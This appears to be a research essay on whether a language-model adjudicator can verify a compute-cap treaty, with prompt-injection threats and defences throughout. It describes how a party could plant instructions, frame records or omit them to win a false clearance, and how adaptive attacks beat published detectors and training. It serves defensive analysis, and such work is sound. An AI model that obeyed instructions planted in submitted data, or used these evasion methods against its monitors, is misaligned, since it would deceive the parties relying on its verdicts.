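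Checking that an object is a real warhead is harder, because the design is secret and the host supplies the object. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures the object's radiation and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. Cankaya describes two examples. CIVET runs jointly written software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware built only to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum. Cankaya writes that three decades of such work have produced no electronic device that both sides trust, except for extremely simple chips. A processor that runs a language model is far more complex.

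In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that keeps the secret out of the instrument. To explain it, they described a host who has two cups of marbles and wants to prove that both hold the same number without revealing the number. The host prepares two buckets and claims that each contains 100 marbles minus that number. The inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then checks that both buckets hold 100.

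If the cups differ, the host can adjust the buckets to compensate, but only by guessing which cup will go into which bucket. The guess will be wrong half the time, so five rounds would have about a 97% chance of exposing the host. In the real version, neutrons pass through the warhead and leave a pattern on detectors that the host has preloaded with the opposite pattern. If the object matches a reference warhead, every detector shows the same total, and the inspector learns nothing about the design.

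The method proves only that two objects match, so the inspector also needs a reference warhead that is certain to be real. It could come from a missile on active duty, chosen without warning, because a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes. For A, the nearest equivalent is a record that its own operations depend on, such as the log a scheduler needs to restart a job after a crash. A false log could ruin weeks of work. But a log is much easier to copy than a warhead, so A could keep a true version for its machines and give the adjudicator a false one, unless B's instruments captured the version the machines used.

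## Which properties must the adjudicator have, and can they be tested?

Even under strict input rules, the adjudicator will read some of A's prose, because the parties would hardly need a language model otherwise. A and B therefore also have to agree on how the adjudicator must respond to that prose. They can state most of their requirements as rules about which changes to a submission may change the verdict. B can then test a rule by running the adjudicator on two versions of an invented submission and comparing the verdicts.

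Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. A program that always answered COMPLIANT would pass nearly every such comparison, so B also needs to test the adjudicator on invented cases with known answers.

### Six properties and a test for each

Text in the submission must never act as an instruction. Let $M(\pi, x)$ be the verdict on submission $x$ under the agreed prompt $\pi$, and let $i$ be an instruction that contains no evidence about A's jobs. Inserting $i$ anywhere in the records must leave the verdict unchanged:

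$$M(\pi,\; x \text{ with } i \text{ inserted}) = M(\pi, x)$$

B can plant harmless requests in invented logs, such as to mention a certain colour in the reasoning, and count how often the model follows them. It should also put the same requests in the prompt, where the model ought to follow them, because a model that ignores a request in both places may have misunderstood it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines the separation of instructions from data and gives a way to estimate it from the model's answers alone, so B could also test a closed model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing that models did not separate the two well enough for practical use, and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably made them do so.

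The adjudicator must also give the same verdict, $M(\pi, T(x)) = M(\pi, x)$, whenever $T$ changes the words or order of a submission $x$ but keeps every fact. B can test this by having another model rewrite a memo 50 times, shuffling the logs, and counting the changed verdicts. B also has to check by hand that a sample of the rewrites keeps every fact, and run the original several times to see how often the verdict changes by chance.

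Maloyan turns such a count into a bound. Let $R$ be the probability that a verdict survives a small change to the input, and $V$ the rate at which attacks succeed. For localised attacks, which make only small changes, Maloyan proves that

$$V \le 1 - R$$

If verdicts survived 97% of small changes to a submission, attacks that rely on such changes would succeed at most 3% of the time. This bound gives B limited assurance, because A writes the whole submission and can make larger changes. Testing random rewordings also shows only how often verdicts change on average, and A would search for a rewording that changes the verdict.

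Swapping the parties' names must not change the verdict either. B can invent 1,000 submissions, copy each one with A's names, places and language replaced by B's, and look at the pairs that get different verdicts. If 30 pairs differ and 15 favour each country, the model is unstable rather than biased. It is almost certainly biased if 27 of the 30 favour A, since a fair coin gives 27 or more heads in 30 tosses only about four times in a million. A model that passes this test might still favour A because it recognises something the swap left unchanged, such as A's brand of chip.

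A must never benefit from leaving out a relevant record. If the full submission leads to NOT COMPLIANT, removing a record that counts against A must not produce COMPLIANT. B can test this by taking invented cases with a known breach, deleting the incriminating records one at a time and in groups, and checking whether any verdict becomes more favorable to A.

No adjudicator can pass this test using the submission alone, because a guilty A's remaining 988 records can look just like an innocent developer's full archive. The adjudicator needs outside evidence of what the submission should contain, such as a list of committed records or a measured total of chip time.

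No single record should be able to turn NOT COMPLIANT into COMPLIANT. A broader rule that no single record may decide the outcome would be wrong for A and B, because one job above the cap is a breach and one genuine record of it should be enough for NOT COMPLIANT. B can test the narrower rule by replacing one record at a time with the most misleading text its testers can write. The rule can hurt an honest A, which might have only one crash report to explain why a job appears twice.

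Finally, the adjudicator must decline to rule when a submission is abnormal. The parties have to define "normal" beforehand, with limits on length, unusual characters, missing fields and warnings from a detector. B can then test this by mixing abnormal submissions with honest ones and counting how many abnormal ones receive a verdict and how many honest ones do not.

Letting the adjudicator decline to give a verdict adds a third possible output, which raises the most that one run can reveal about A from 1 bit to about 1.6. A must also face consequences when the adjudicator declines. Otherwise, a guilty A would submit something abnormal on purpose, because it would rather have no verdict than NOT COMPLIANT.

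### Prompts, training and detectors

Developers teach a model the instruction hierarchy by rewarding it for following the operator when a document asks for something else. Wallace and colleagues proposed this training in 2024, and *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a newer dataset for it. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 with this training. In those tests, existing attacks that were not tailored to the defence succeeded 68% of the time on one benchmark and 75% on another.

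Other defences do not change the model's weights. Li and colleagues tested eight of these, and the table shows how five performed on judges that scored translations. Without a defence, attacks on these judges succeeded roughly 60% of the time. For the two methods that reject suspicious text, the last column gives the share of honest inputs they accepted. For the other three, it shows how well they preserved the judge's ordinary scores.

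| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal function kept |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text into unusual tokens | 17% | 30% |
| Rejecting text with improbable passages | 22% | 40% |
| Asking another model whether the text contains an attack | 27% | 67% |
| Marking where the submitted text begins and ends | 61% | 93% |
| Repeating the task after the submitted text | 64% | 92% |

Marking the text and repeating the task did not protect the judge, though they did it little harm. Even the detector model, the best compromise of the eight, rejected a third of honest inputs. An adjudicator that screened each of A's 1,000 records separately would need a far more precise detector, one that wrongly rejected at most about one record in 20,000, to keep the chance of a false alarm on an honest submission below 5%.

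### What adaptive attacks did to published defences

Many defences look better in publications than they are, because their developers tested them on fixed lists of old attacks. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. The attacks came from several kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 participants. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original publications had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

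Prompting, training and detectors all failed:

- Marking trusted text and repeating the task had held fixed attacks to as little as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- A model trained to resist injections went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of four detectors let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded every time. One automated attack redefined the terms of the task without including any order to disobey. A could do much the same with the word "job", and a detector looking for commands would probably miss it.

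Nasr and colleagues also broke defences that rely on a secret, which is relevant to Rinberg's idea of letting B put a secret filter in front of an open adjudicator. One such defence runs the model a second time on a hidden dummy task and compares its behaviour. The search beat this defence 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full information. But the search used results from repeated attempts, whereas A would get only one attempt at B's filter, so A's chance of success should be lower.

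Few defences have held up since then, and the best results are for protecting secrets rather than verdicts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer for the secret before releasing it prevented any leak in 15,000 attacks. Similar code would protect A's secrets but could not detect a false COMPLIANT verdict.

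*WARD* (2026), a detector for AI systems that browse the web, still caught nearly all injections when attackers targeted the detector itself. Its developers ran those tests, so outside attackers may do better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that even the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest query budget.

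*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that lasting defences tend to rely on something the attacker cannot easily change, such as the provenance of a text or disagreement between models. On that view, the taps and signatures that B installs in A's data centres may protect the adjudicator more than another round of training would.

### Separating the model that reads from the one that acts

Database engineers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database carried them out. Engineers solved it by fixing the structure of each query before adding the user's text, so the database could only treat that text as data. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this works because database queries have a strict grammar. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so the separation has to happen outside the model.

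CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind:

1. One model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and returns the values that the program asks for. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and blocks any action that the rules forbid for values from that source.

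According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with planted instructions, and no attack of the kinds it was meant to stop succeeded. An undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens.

A and B have already fixed the program by signing a plan, which can have a model extract the job sizes and ordinary code compare them with the cap. Separation would go further by showing the model only one record at a time. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause its own misclassification but can't affect how the system treats the other files. In A's case, a planted sentence could falsify the size of one job but not the sizes of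 the other 999.

This helps if only a few records contain planted text. But A can plant a sentence in each of the 12 records that matter, and the program will then compare 12 false numbers with the cap. In another of their examples, an assistant must email today's calendar to the user's boss, and the program fixes the recipient in advance. Text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change the message. The adjudicator's verdict corresponds to the message, so planted text can change it too.

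Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the principle that untrusted text a model has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The adjudicator can't follow this principle by doing less, as an email assistant can, because its only action is to announce a verdict, and the verdict has to depend on what A submitted. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks of this kind the field's deepest open problem. CaMeL's developers list misleading text as something it does not try to prevent.

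Some early evidence suggests that separation survives adaptive attacks when it is applied to actions. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks every action an AI agent tries to take against a set of permissions. On a small open model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 45% to 27%. The researchers work for a company that sells agent security, tried only one tailored attack, and acknowledge that it may have been weak.

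### Voting over isolated groups of records

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has a mathematical guarantee that none of the detectors or training methods can offer. It was designed for systems that search a collection of documents and answer questions from the passages they find. In these systems, one false passage can be enough to change the answer. RobustRAG splits the passages into separate groups and has the model answer from each group without seeing the rest. A program then combines the answers in a way that limits each group's influence. If the possible answers are fixed in advance, as with a yes-or-no verdict, the program can count votes.

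Suppose the enclave distributes A's 1,000 records at random over nine groups. On average, the 12 oversized jobs will reach

$$9\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{12}\right) \approx 6.8$$

of them. If the model judges every group correctly, a typical result is 7 votes to 2 for NOT COMPLIANT. Each group that A manages to flip takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so one flip makes it 6 to 3 and two flips make it 5 to 4. The third flip reverses the verdict, with 5 votes to 4 for COMPLIANT.

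| Vote for NOT COMPLIANT | Groups A must flip to reverse it |
|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 5 |
| 8 to 1 | 4 |
| 7 to 2 | 3 |
| 6 to 3 | 2 |
| 5 to 4 | 1 |

Xiang and colleagues' rule applies to an attacker who can add passages but can't alter existing ones. An added vote helps the losing side without taking anything from the winner, so the result stands as long as the winner's lead is larger than the number of added votes. A lead of 7 to 2 is safe against four added votes, but against only two votes switched from the winner to the loser.

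Within its limits, the guarantee holds whatever the hostile text says and however much the attacker knows about the system. On one set of questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. The proof guaranteed a correct answer under attack for 38% of the questions, while the ordinary system had no such guarantee. Known attacks that had succeeded more than 90% of the time succeeded about 10% of the time against RobustRAG.

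However, the method's limits rule it out in A's case. It can work only if useful honest passages outnumber hostile ones, and most of the experiments involved one hostile passage in ten. In the standard test of *PRA-RAG* (2026), a newer method with provable guarantees, at most 20% of the passages are hostile. These assumptions are reasonable for a web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. But A writes every record, so it can put the same sentence in all 12 oversized jobs and reach every group that would have voted against it. Voting would protect both sides better against an outsider, such as a contractor who plants text in a few of A's records without A's knowledge.

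Majority voting is also a poor fit for this question. If A had run a single oversized job, eight groups would correctly find nothing and outvote the ninth, even without an attack. The plan could instead return NOT COMPLIANT if any group found a breach. A would then have to flip all seven groups, but if each group raised a false alarm 5% of the time, an honest A would fail 37% of the time.

Splitting the records can also separate pieces of evidence that only make sense together. If five consecutive jobs were really one, a model could notice their matching fingerprints only if it saw two neighbouring jobs together. With nine random groups, the chance that at least one neighbouring pair lands in the same group is 38%. Larger groups would keep more of the evidence together but leave fewer votes.

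Voting would work better if the groups came from different sources. Some could hold A's logs, and others could hold readings from B's network taps, the chip manufacturer or the power company. If A could alter only three of the nine groups, and at least five of the other six reached the right answer, A could not reverse the result. The parties could also have different models vote on the same text, as in the panel described earlier. A committee of seven models cut the success rate of Maloyan's attack on a small open model from 73.8% to 19.3%.

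### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Since no proof covers a submission that A wrote in full, B has to rely on tests. If an adjudicator fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

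| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. If B's testers drew their 300 attacks at random from some collection, B has learned how often attacks from that collection succeed, but A would choose its attack deliberately. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) warns that a defence chosen for its score on a fixed collection can fail once an attacker optimises against it.

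The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 300 attacks are 30 variants each of 10 basic ideas, and all the variants of an idea succeed or fail together. B has then effectively run only 10 tests, and a clean result shows only that the failure rate is below 26%.

A more realistic trial would be a full attack campaign, in which a tester takes one set of invented records and searches for a working submission as A would. If each campaign makes 30,000 attempts at a minute each, 300 campaigns require 9 million minutes of computing, which would take about two months with 100 copies of the model or about six days with 1,000. A state could afford this, but the result would still depend on how good the testers' search method was.

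A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injections, describes attacking the trained models with an automated search. In most cases the search never had even a partial success to learn from, so it could not improve. The researchers declined to report this as evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues make the more general point that a test can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is sound.

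B can be more certain about the parts of the system that contain no model. The parties can prove that a filter outputs only the agreed verdicts, or that a program returns NOT COMPLIANT whenever a listed record is missing. If they move more of the decision into such code, they rely less on the 300 trials.

### Why each side may withhold its best attack

A and B could test the adjudicator together, and rival AI developers already do something similar. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes for AI security. According to *Beam Model Technical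 Report* (2026), the competition has become a recurring one involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and several developers are jointly funding a prize for new attacks.

Those companies compete for customers, but they all want attackers to fail, whereas A wants an attack on the adjudicator to succeed. If A finds an attack during joint testing and reports it, the developers will fix the weakness and A will lose its best chance of a false COMPLIANT. If A reports nothing, B can't tell whether A found no attack or is hiding one.

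A simple comparison shows when a party would report. Let $v$ be the value of keeping a working attack, $\ell$ the harm if the rival used the same attack, $q$ the chance that the rival will find it too, and $b$ the reward for reporting it. The party gains by reporting if

$$b + q\ell > v$$

A party that has obeyed the cap has little use for an attack, so $v$ is small and a modest reward is enough to get the party to report one. For a party with 12 oversized jobs to hide, $v$ may exceed any reward the other side would pay. The attacks reported in joint testing therefore come mainly from parties that would not have used them.

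B also has reasons not to report an attack it knows about. If the same model will later judge B's records, B may want to save the attack for its own use. Reporting it would teach A a technique that might work again in a slightly different form. B may also prefer to search A's records for that technique without A knowing what B is looking for.

The parties can remove some of these reasons. If one model judges A and a different one judges B, B gains less by hiding a flaw in the model that judges A, though some attacks would work on both. The parties could also run the tests inside an enclave that releases only whether any attack succeeded, so B could veto a weak model without showing A how to break it. But neither arrangement gives A a reason to reveal its own attack.

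Neutral testers offered a large prize could find some of the attacks A conceals. They would need realistic logs to practise on, and A might refuse to supply those logs for fear of revealing how it operates. A can rehearse on its real records. Even if the neutral testers also find nothing in 300 trials, the 1% limit doesn't apply to an attack that A has kept to itself.

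## What can be done when a verdict is suspected of having been manipulated?

Tests before the run can't rule out an attack that A has kept secret, so the agreement also needs a procedure for verdicts that one side later doubts. An honest A may receive NOT COMPLIANT by mistake, or a guilty A may have obtained COMPLIANT through manipulation. The best-developed procedure, in *Auditor in a box*, handles only a mistaken NOT COMPLIANT.

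### How a wrongly accused party appeals

Rinberg starts from the observation that if the adjudicator flags an innocent party, some piece of evidence exists that would show the flag to be wrong. The accused party is the one most likely to have this evidence and has every reason to produce it. It gets a fixed period to submit the evidence to the enclave, in one of two forms:

- a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error that set off the flag, after which the adjudicator runs again;
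- a second question whose answer clears up a misunderstanding, for example by showing that what looked like a public figure's name is an internal product name.

The first form is risky for A and B. If A's log gives a job's size in the wrong unit, A needs to correct it, but A would also change figures if it were cheating. The corrected record would no longer match the fingerprint A published. A safer rule would require A to leave the original in place, add the correction as a separate record, and support it with evidence A can't alter, such as B's power readings.

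The adjudicator answers the second question under a prompt that both sides have signed, so neither can use the appeal to extract data or widen the inquiry. But B must approve the question without seeing the records, and A could word it so that a true answer misleads.

The enclave logs every appeal in the public ledger, where it can add entries but not remove them. The ledger also lists the signatures on the plan, each data submission and the verdict at each stage, but not the data itself. A language model in the enclave writes short summaries of successful appeals, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." An honest party's entries should show an occasional correction that succeeded on the first attempt, while a party searching for an edit that fools the adjudicator would accumulate rejections. If each dishonest appeal had an independent 5% chance of success, A would need 14 attempts for an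 even chance of winning at least one.

The ledger doesn't record attempts that A rehearses on its own copy of the model, so it is more useful for the parties to draw the appeal model at random after A has filed. They could also replace the free-text summary, which planted text might influence, with a choice from 16 agreed reasons. That choice would reveal only 4 bits of information.

### Why appeals let the adjudicator flag more readily

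If appeals can easily correct false accusations, the parties can set the adjudicator to flag more submissions and so miss fewer breaches. Suppose a cautious setting flags 1% of honest submissions and misses 30% of breaches, while a sensitive setting flags 20% of honest submissions and misses 10% of breaches. Suppose also that 95% of honest appeals and 5% of dishonest ones succeed.

| | Cautious, no appeals | Sensitive, no appeals | Sensitive, with appeals |
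|---|---|---|---|
| Honest party ends with NOT COMPLIANT | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Guilty party ends with COMPLIANT | 30% | 10% | 14.5% |

With appeals, the sensitive setting produces no more false accusations than the cautious one and misses about half as many breaches. But one honest submission in five goes to appeal, and each appeal reveals a little more about A's records. The advantage disappears if guilty parties win more than about 22% of their appeals, and nobody has measured how often they win. Rinberg says that no hostile counterparty has yet tried to break the prototype.

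### Why nobody appeals against a false clearance

Rinberg expects the procedure to resolve "basically any dispute". But a false COMPLIANT verdict doesn't lead to a dispute, because A has the evidence but doesn't want to use it, and B has seen only the verdict, without the reasons for it.

B's suspicions would probably arise from evidence outside the adjudication, perhaps months later. A might release a model that seems to have needed more computing than A's declared jobs used, or one of A's engineers might defect. By then, the operator may have deleted the submission, as Forethought's sketch of a confidential auditor requires. To correct a false clearance, the parties must therefore either keep the submission or have someone else examine it before deletion.

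### Keeping the submission for a better model

A can't test its inputs on a future model, so later review by one would help most against planted text and somewhat against framing. It wouldn't reveal 12 jobs that A never submitted.

For monitoring customers' conversations, *Auditor in a box* already replaces deletion with encrypted storage. The enclave creates a pair of keys and publishes the encryption key. The decryption key never leaves the enclave in readable form, and only the same verified software on the same chip can recover it. This protects the archive but makes later review difficult, because installing a better model could change the software and a broken chip would make the archive unreadable. The original software would need a way to pass the key to a successor that both sides had signed, and thieves could also target that transfer.

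Rinberg acknowledges that stored logs could leak through poor security, though only in encrypted form. A thief could copy them now and wait for someone to find a flaw in the chip. A's secrets will probably lose value over time, so an expiry date would limit the damage.

In Cankaya's design, the data never leave A's site, even in encrypted form. B holds only hashes, so it has no archive that anyone could steal. The sealed machine can still erase everything after each run, because A can reload the files for a review.

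A review of the verdict has to use the same files the adjudicator used. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about audits of machine learning on private data, where a party may change its inputs before the audit. Its system, Arc, issues a short cryptographic receipt when the model is trained or used, and later checks the inputs against it. For A and B, the enclave's signed fingerprint of each submission would serve as the receipt. Arc must also identify anyone who interrupts an audit, since otherwise a party could block it without consequences.

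A could still claim to have lost the files once it learns that a better model will read them. Cankaya counts missing data as a failed check, but this deters A only if the penalty for failing is as heavy as the penalty for exposure. *Calling out Cheaters*, by Asharov and Orlandi, describes the same escape in cryptographic protocols, where a cheater who receives a question it can't answer quits the protocol. Its solution is to make each party lock in its answers to every possible question before it learns which one the other side has chosen. B could get a similar effect by holding an encrypted copy of the archive from the start, but that would bring back the risk of theft.

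*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* describes how to answer later questions without handing over the archive. A developer publishes commitments to its data and model, computes the answer privately, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that shows the computation was correct and reveals nothing else. Cankaya treats such proofs as a fallback until they mature. They would also certify only that the answer was correctly computed from the committed data, so B would still have to choose a computation that text planted in that data can't mislead.

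### Opening a random share to human reviewers

A person reading a job description addressed to the adjudicator would see at once that something was wrong. After each COMPLIANT verdict, a random draw could decide whether an agreed panel opens the submission. The panel would tell B only whether it found manipulation.

It matters whether the panel samples records or whole submissions. If it reads 50 of the 1,000 records, it will miss a single planted sentence 95% of the time. If it instead reads one submission in 20 in full, and A has to cheat every week for a year, it has a 93% chance of opening at least one manipulated submission. The panel could also read the adjudicator's reasoning, which might point it to the suspicious record.

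Human review is the hardest of the three remedies to reconcile with the promise of deletion, because the parties can't erase what reviewers remember. A could insist on a veto over reviewers and require them to read in its own building without taking notes. If the panel reads soon after the verdict, nothing has to be stored for long, so theft is less of a risk than with an archive. Waiting a year would make the secrets less sensitive but would require an archive.

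### Letting B demand a second run

Repeating the run with the same model and prompt would achieve little, because an attack that worked once would probably work again. The second run needs a different model, drawn after A has committed to its submission. If A's injection carried over at 62.6%, the highest transfer rate Maloyan reported, it would still fail on the second model about 37% of the time.

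B's right to a second run must be in the original plan. Changing the plan later would require both parties' signatures, as in the similar protocol in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, and a guilty A would refuse to sign after receiving a COMPLIANT verdict.

A contradictory second verdict wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose B initially puts the chance of a breach at 20%, a guilty A fools the first model half the time, and each model independently flags 5% of honest submissions. If the first verdict is COMPLIANT and the second is NOT COMPLIANT,

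$$P(\text{breach}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.374}{0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.374 + 0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.50$$

so A is as likely to be innocent as guilty. The agreement would have to send such cases to an appeal or to the panel.

The submission has to be kept only until B's deadline for demanding the run. A 30-day deadline comes close to the promised deletion and leaves little time for theft, but B would rarely learn of anything suspicious that soon.

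Each extra run also gives B another bit about A's records, so A would want to limit the number of runs. But if B may demand only three runs a year and has used them all by June, A can cheat safely until December. Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem since the Cold War. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a model by Dresher in which an inspector must spread a few inspections over many periods while a potential violator counts them. A random draw avoids the problem because there is no fixed number of runs to use up.

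### How likely discovery has to be

These remedies can deter manipulation without exposing every manipulated verdict. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell analysed a type of party they believed was common in business, politics and diplomacy, one that cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Their protocols guarantee that honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor. Cankaya applies the idea to rival states and points out that it favours the defender, because a party that must stay hidden can't fail even once.

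For A, let $s$ be the probability that manipulation succeeds, $G$ the gain if it does, $q$ the probability that somebody later discovers the attempt, and $L$ the cost of discovery. Manipulation doesn't pay if

$$qL > sG$$

With $s = 0.5$, $G = 10$ and $L = 100$, the expected gain is 5, so discovery must be likelier than 5%.

Here $q$ covers all attempts, including those that fail. If the parties review only COMPLIANT verdicts, they see only the half of A's attempts that succeeded, so the review must expose more than 10% of those. Asharov and Orlandi assume instead that a cheater either gets caught or succeeds, so the chance of getting caught must exceed $G/(G+L)$, about 9.1% with these numbers.

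Reviewers also make mistakes. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes inspection models that include the chance of a false alarm and of missing a violation. If the panel recognises 60% of the manipulated submissions it reads, it has to open more than one COMPLIANT verdict in six to expose more than 10% of all manipulated submissions.

The agreement should fix this rate in advance rather than let B decide each time. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out the standard model, in which an inspector pays $k$ to inspect and earns $r$ for catching an offender. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects with probability $G/L$, and the other party offends with probability $k/r$. Doubling the penalty would therefore halve inspections and leave offences unchanged. If the agreement fixes the rate of review, however, a higher penalty does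 strengthen deterrence.

### What a company and a state stand to lose

A court can order a company that manipulated an adjudicator to produce documents and pay damages, and its customers may leave. Asharov and Orlandi argue that proof that convinces outsiders deters cheating much more than the victim's private knowledge does. Their protocols give the victim a certificate that anyone can check and nobody can forge against an innocent party, without revealing the victim's secrets. If such proof raised $L$ from 100 to 400, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating would fall from 5% to 1.25%.

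How much B could prove depends on the method A used. If A planted an instruction, the enclave could sign a statement that quotes it and identifies the committed record containing it. If A left something out, B would need proof from outside the submission. If A relied on framing, the enclave may have nothing to certify, because every sentence was true and A can say its engineers always write that way.

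No court can reliably punish a state, so its loss depends mainly on how B responds, for example by leaving the agreement, resuming large training jobs or imposing sanctions. *Recursive Inspection Games* mentions another possible consequence, much tighter surveillance of an identified violator. Together, these losses could exceed any fine, but B may decide that a damaged agreement is better than none, and A may count on that. A state may also gain more if the forbidden jobs give it a military advantage.

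A state can also blame a failed check on a fault. Cankaya notes that the cause could be cheating, a hardware error or software that misjudged an unusual case. If B accepts A's excuses, A loses little when its cheating is discovered. But if B treats every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, and Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on stages of disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice, but doesn't specify what the stages should be.

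Let $a$ be the chance that a discovery leads to the loss $L$. The condition becomes $q\,a\,L > sG$. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | $s$ | $G$ | $L$ | $a$ | Discovery must be likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, untested attack | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 5% |
| Company, rehearsed attack | 0.95 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 9.5% |
| State, rehearsed attack, larger gain | 0.95 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 47.5% |
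| Same state, excuses work half the time | 0.95 | 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 95% |

Random review of a few submissions could deter the companies but not the states. Agreeing in advance on how to tell a fault from cheating would bring the last figure back to 47.5% at best. If input rules and a more robust adjudicator cut A's chance of success to 10%, the threshold would fall to 10% even if A's excuses still worked half the time.
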